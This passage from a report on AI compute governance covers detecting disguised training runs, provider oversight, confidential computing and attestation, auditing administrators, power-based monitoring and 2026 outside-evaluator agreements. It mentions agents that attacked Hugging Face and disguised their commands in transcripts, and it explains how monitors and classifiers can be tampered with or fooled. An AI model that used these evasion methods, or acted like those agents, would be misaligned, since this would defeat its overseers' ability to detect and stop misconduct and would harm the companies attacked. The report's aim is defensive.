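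Disguise lowers the accuracy much further. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds and improved the classifier after each round. It caught every disguise it had learned from. In the last round they let the evader study the classifier's inner workings, and it caught only 43% to 87% of the new disguises. When they spread the disguised training over several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6%, because the GPUs have to exchange data and this traffic is hard to hide. Frontier models need thousands of GPUs, so the single-GPU case, where the classifier did worst, is less important. But the largest machines in the experiments had only eight GPUs.

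These studies are therefore good evidence about undisguised jobs of familiar types, and weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the line between training and inference may also stop being reliable as developers get more out of computation at the time of use. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, since the model spends much of the run generating text and using tools.

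A correct label can also be useless for finding misconduct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, which uses a trained model without changing it, so a perfect classifier would have labelled their model's work as inference.

### Providers as regulatory intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that providers help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. Providers would protect customers' models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, check customers' statements about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Before renting out a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, a provider would verify the customer's identity and ask what the cluster was for. It would then compare the answer with its measurements and investigate mismatches.

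The most obvious objection is privacy, since customers put trade secrets and personal data on rented machines and may not want the provider to watch them on a government's behalf. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme needs mostly data that providers already collect, and would apply only to the few customers who rent very large clusters. Providers could also limit their reports to the government to cases where they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect the contents of a job fairly well, but a competitor can still learn about a company's plans from its use of computing power.

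Providers also have commercial reasons to object. Customers might move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues suggest international agreements, perhaps with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. These agreements would be hard to reach, because a country that stayed out could attract the business that the others lost. The cost of compliance could also favour the largest providers, which Heim and colleagues suggest addressing with shared standards and free tools.

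A customer might also split one training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold were just above the computation used for current models, the customer would need more than ten large providers, and few exist. Their argument depends on regulators keeping the threshold up to date.

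Heim and colleagues' proposal is weakest when the AI developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to its owner, as several leading developers do, because the company would then be checking itself. For these cases, they suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection. The proposal also suits large training runs much better than misbehaving agents, which can do serious damage with very little computing power.

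### How confidential computing works

Software on the host machine can normally read the memory of any virtual machine it runs. A company that rents GPUs therefore has to trust the provider's staff not to copy its model's weights. Confidential computing removes most of this need for trust by having the processor protect the virtual machine from its host:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read.
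2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, a digest of the first software it loads.
3. The customer, or someone else who wants to check the machine, sends it a random number. The processor returns a report containing that number and the measurement, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If they match, the customer sends the machine its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

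The check in the last two steps is called remote attestation. The random number stops a dishonest host from replaying an old report. On Kubernetes, the measured software can then check the digest of each container image and enforce a policy, such as barring cluster administrators from opening a shell in the pod. Some recent GPUs can also attest to their identity and encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU.

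The encryption hides a customer's misconduct as effectively as it hides the customer's secrets. If an agent in a confidential virtual machine starts attacking other companies, the provider can't inspect the machine's memory to see what the agent is doing. The provider can still measure how long the machine runs and how much power and network traffic it uses, and can block its connections or switch it off. Confidential computing therefore makes misconduct much harder to detect, but not much harder to stop.

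One compromise is to include a monitor in the measured software. The customer could then prove to an auditor that the monitor was running when the job began, and the monitor could send the auditor encrypted records that the provider could not read. But like any monitor inside a job's virtual machine, it would be open to tampering.

### What attestation can and cannot prove

Suppose an auditor receives an attestation report for a coding agent that started at 14:00. If the measured software checks images and policies as described above, the report can prove that the approved image started on a genuine processor under a policy that required logging. At 14:20 the agent downloads and runs a program. A new report at 14:30 would normally not show this, because it would contain the same measurement the processor took at start-up. Some systems can add measurements later, but only of things that the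 software inside the machine is set up to measure.

The auditor must also know what the approved software does. A digest doesn't show this, so somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that building it produces an image with that digest. This goes further than the signature check at admission, which establishes only who approved an image.

Each report covers a single machine. An operator could supply perfect reports for 900 nodes and run a forbidden job on another hundred the auditor doesn't know about. The operator may also own the hardware and so be able to tamper with it. In 2025, several academic teams defeated the memory protections of major processors by attaching equipment to them. Such an attack is a remote risk for someone renting machines from a large cloud provider, but a serious one for an auditor who distrusts the hardware's owner.

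Heim and colleagues expect that customers could eventually use this technology to prove more detailed facts, such as which data they trained a model on, without revealing anything else. In 2024, they judged that providers could not yet check such facts without direct access to the customer's code or data.

### Who watches the administrator

A cluster administrator can switch off or weaken most of the policies, logs and sensors described so far. Adding more permission checks inside the cluster doesn't help much, because administrators decide who has which permissions.

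A better approach is to have somebody else keep the records, such as a separate security team or an auditor. If the logs are too sensitive to leave the company, the auditor can hold only the latest fingerprint of the hash chain described earlier, which reveals nothing about the entries but would expose a later edit.

The auditor needs a second source to compare with the log, because custody of the log doesn't help with jobs that never appeared in it. For example, a provider might bill an operator for 4,000 GPUs over 30 days, or 2.88 million GPU-hours. If the operator's records account for only 2.6 million, 280,000 GPU-hours are missing, equal to about 389 GPUs running all month. Those GPUs may have been idle or broken, and the provider's power measurements could help rule that out.

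Auditors can also test the controls directly. They could submit a harmless job that breaks a rule, without warning the administrators, and check that the API server refuses it and that the refusal appears in the separately held log. They could also stage an alarm to see whether anyone responds, which was the weak point at both companies in July.

### Measurements the operator cannot edit

If the operator owns the machines, there is no provider's bill to compare with the logs. GPU measurements are also of limited use. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's own software reads them and could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their classifier works against a hardware owner only with three additional protections. The measurements must come from a source the operator can't alter, a key in the hardware must sign them in a way that prevents replay, and attestation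 must cover the monitoring software.

An auditor could instead clamp a sensor to the GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this on one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during updates raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

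An auditor can also detect forbidden work without having examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used a single GPU and a very small model.

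This method depends on a calibration recording that includes idle time and contains no training. When Kimpson left idle time out, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so an auditor would quickly notice the mistake. Including training in the recording was more dangerous. About 90 seconds of it in a recording of roughly half an hour completely hid one kind of disguised training, and no alarms revealed the problem. A test with undisguised training would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still caught that kind. An auditor should therefore control the machine during the recording and test the monitor with disguised training too.

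Sensors on every GPU would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose using a single meter on a building's power supply to detect the rhythm of training. In their simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of measurement caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would trigger false alarms.

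### What developers agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The accord left open who would pay the evaluators and what they could see.

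Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need approval to publish. One of them, Accenture, already had a business partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties.

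OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the four firms may use source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently.

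In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher said that the evaluators have narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism is fair if one judges the programme by the promise of employee-like access, though four months earlier outsiders had no such arrangement.

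OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use, and another before its release. It names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers. OpenAI now holds that frontier models should train without live internet access.

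A safety case for training might claim that no job can reach the internet. An auditor could check this against the cluster's network rules, its flow records and the results of the tests in which OpenAI's own models try to break out. But the published descriptions of the evaluators' access do not mention audit logs or flow records. "Monitoring systems" might include some of these records, and METR's broad access at Anthropic might too, but neither company has said so. Some of the July agents disguised their commands in the transcripts, so an evaluator who read only transcripts could miss an action that left a clear trace in the cluster's records.
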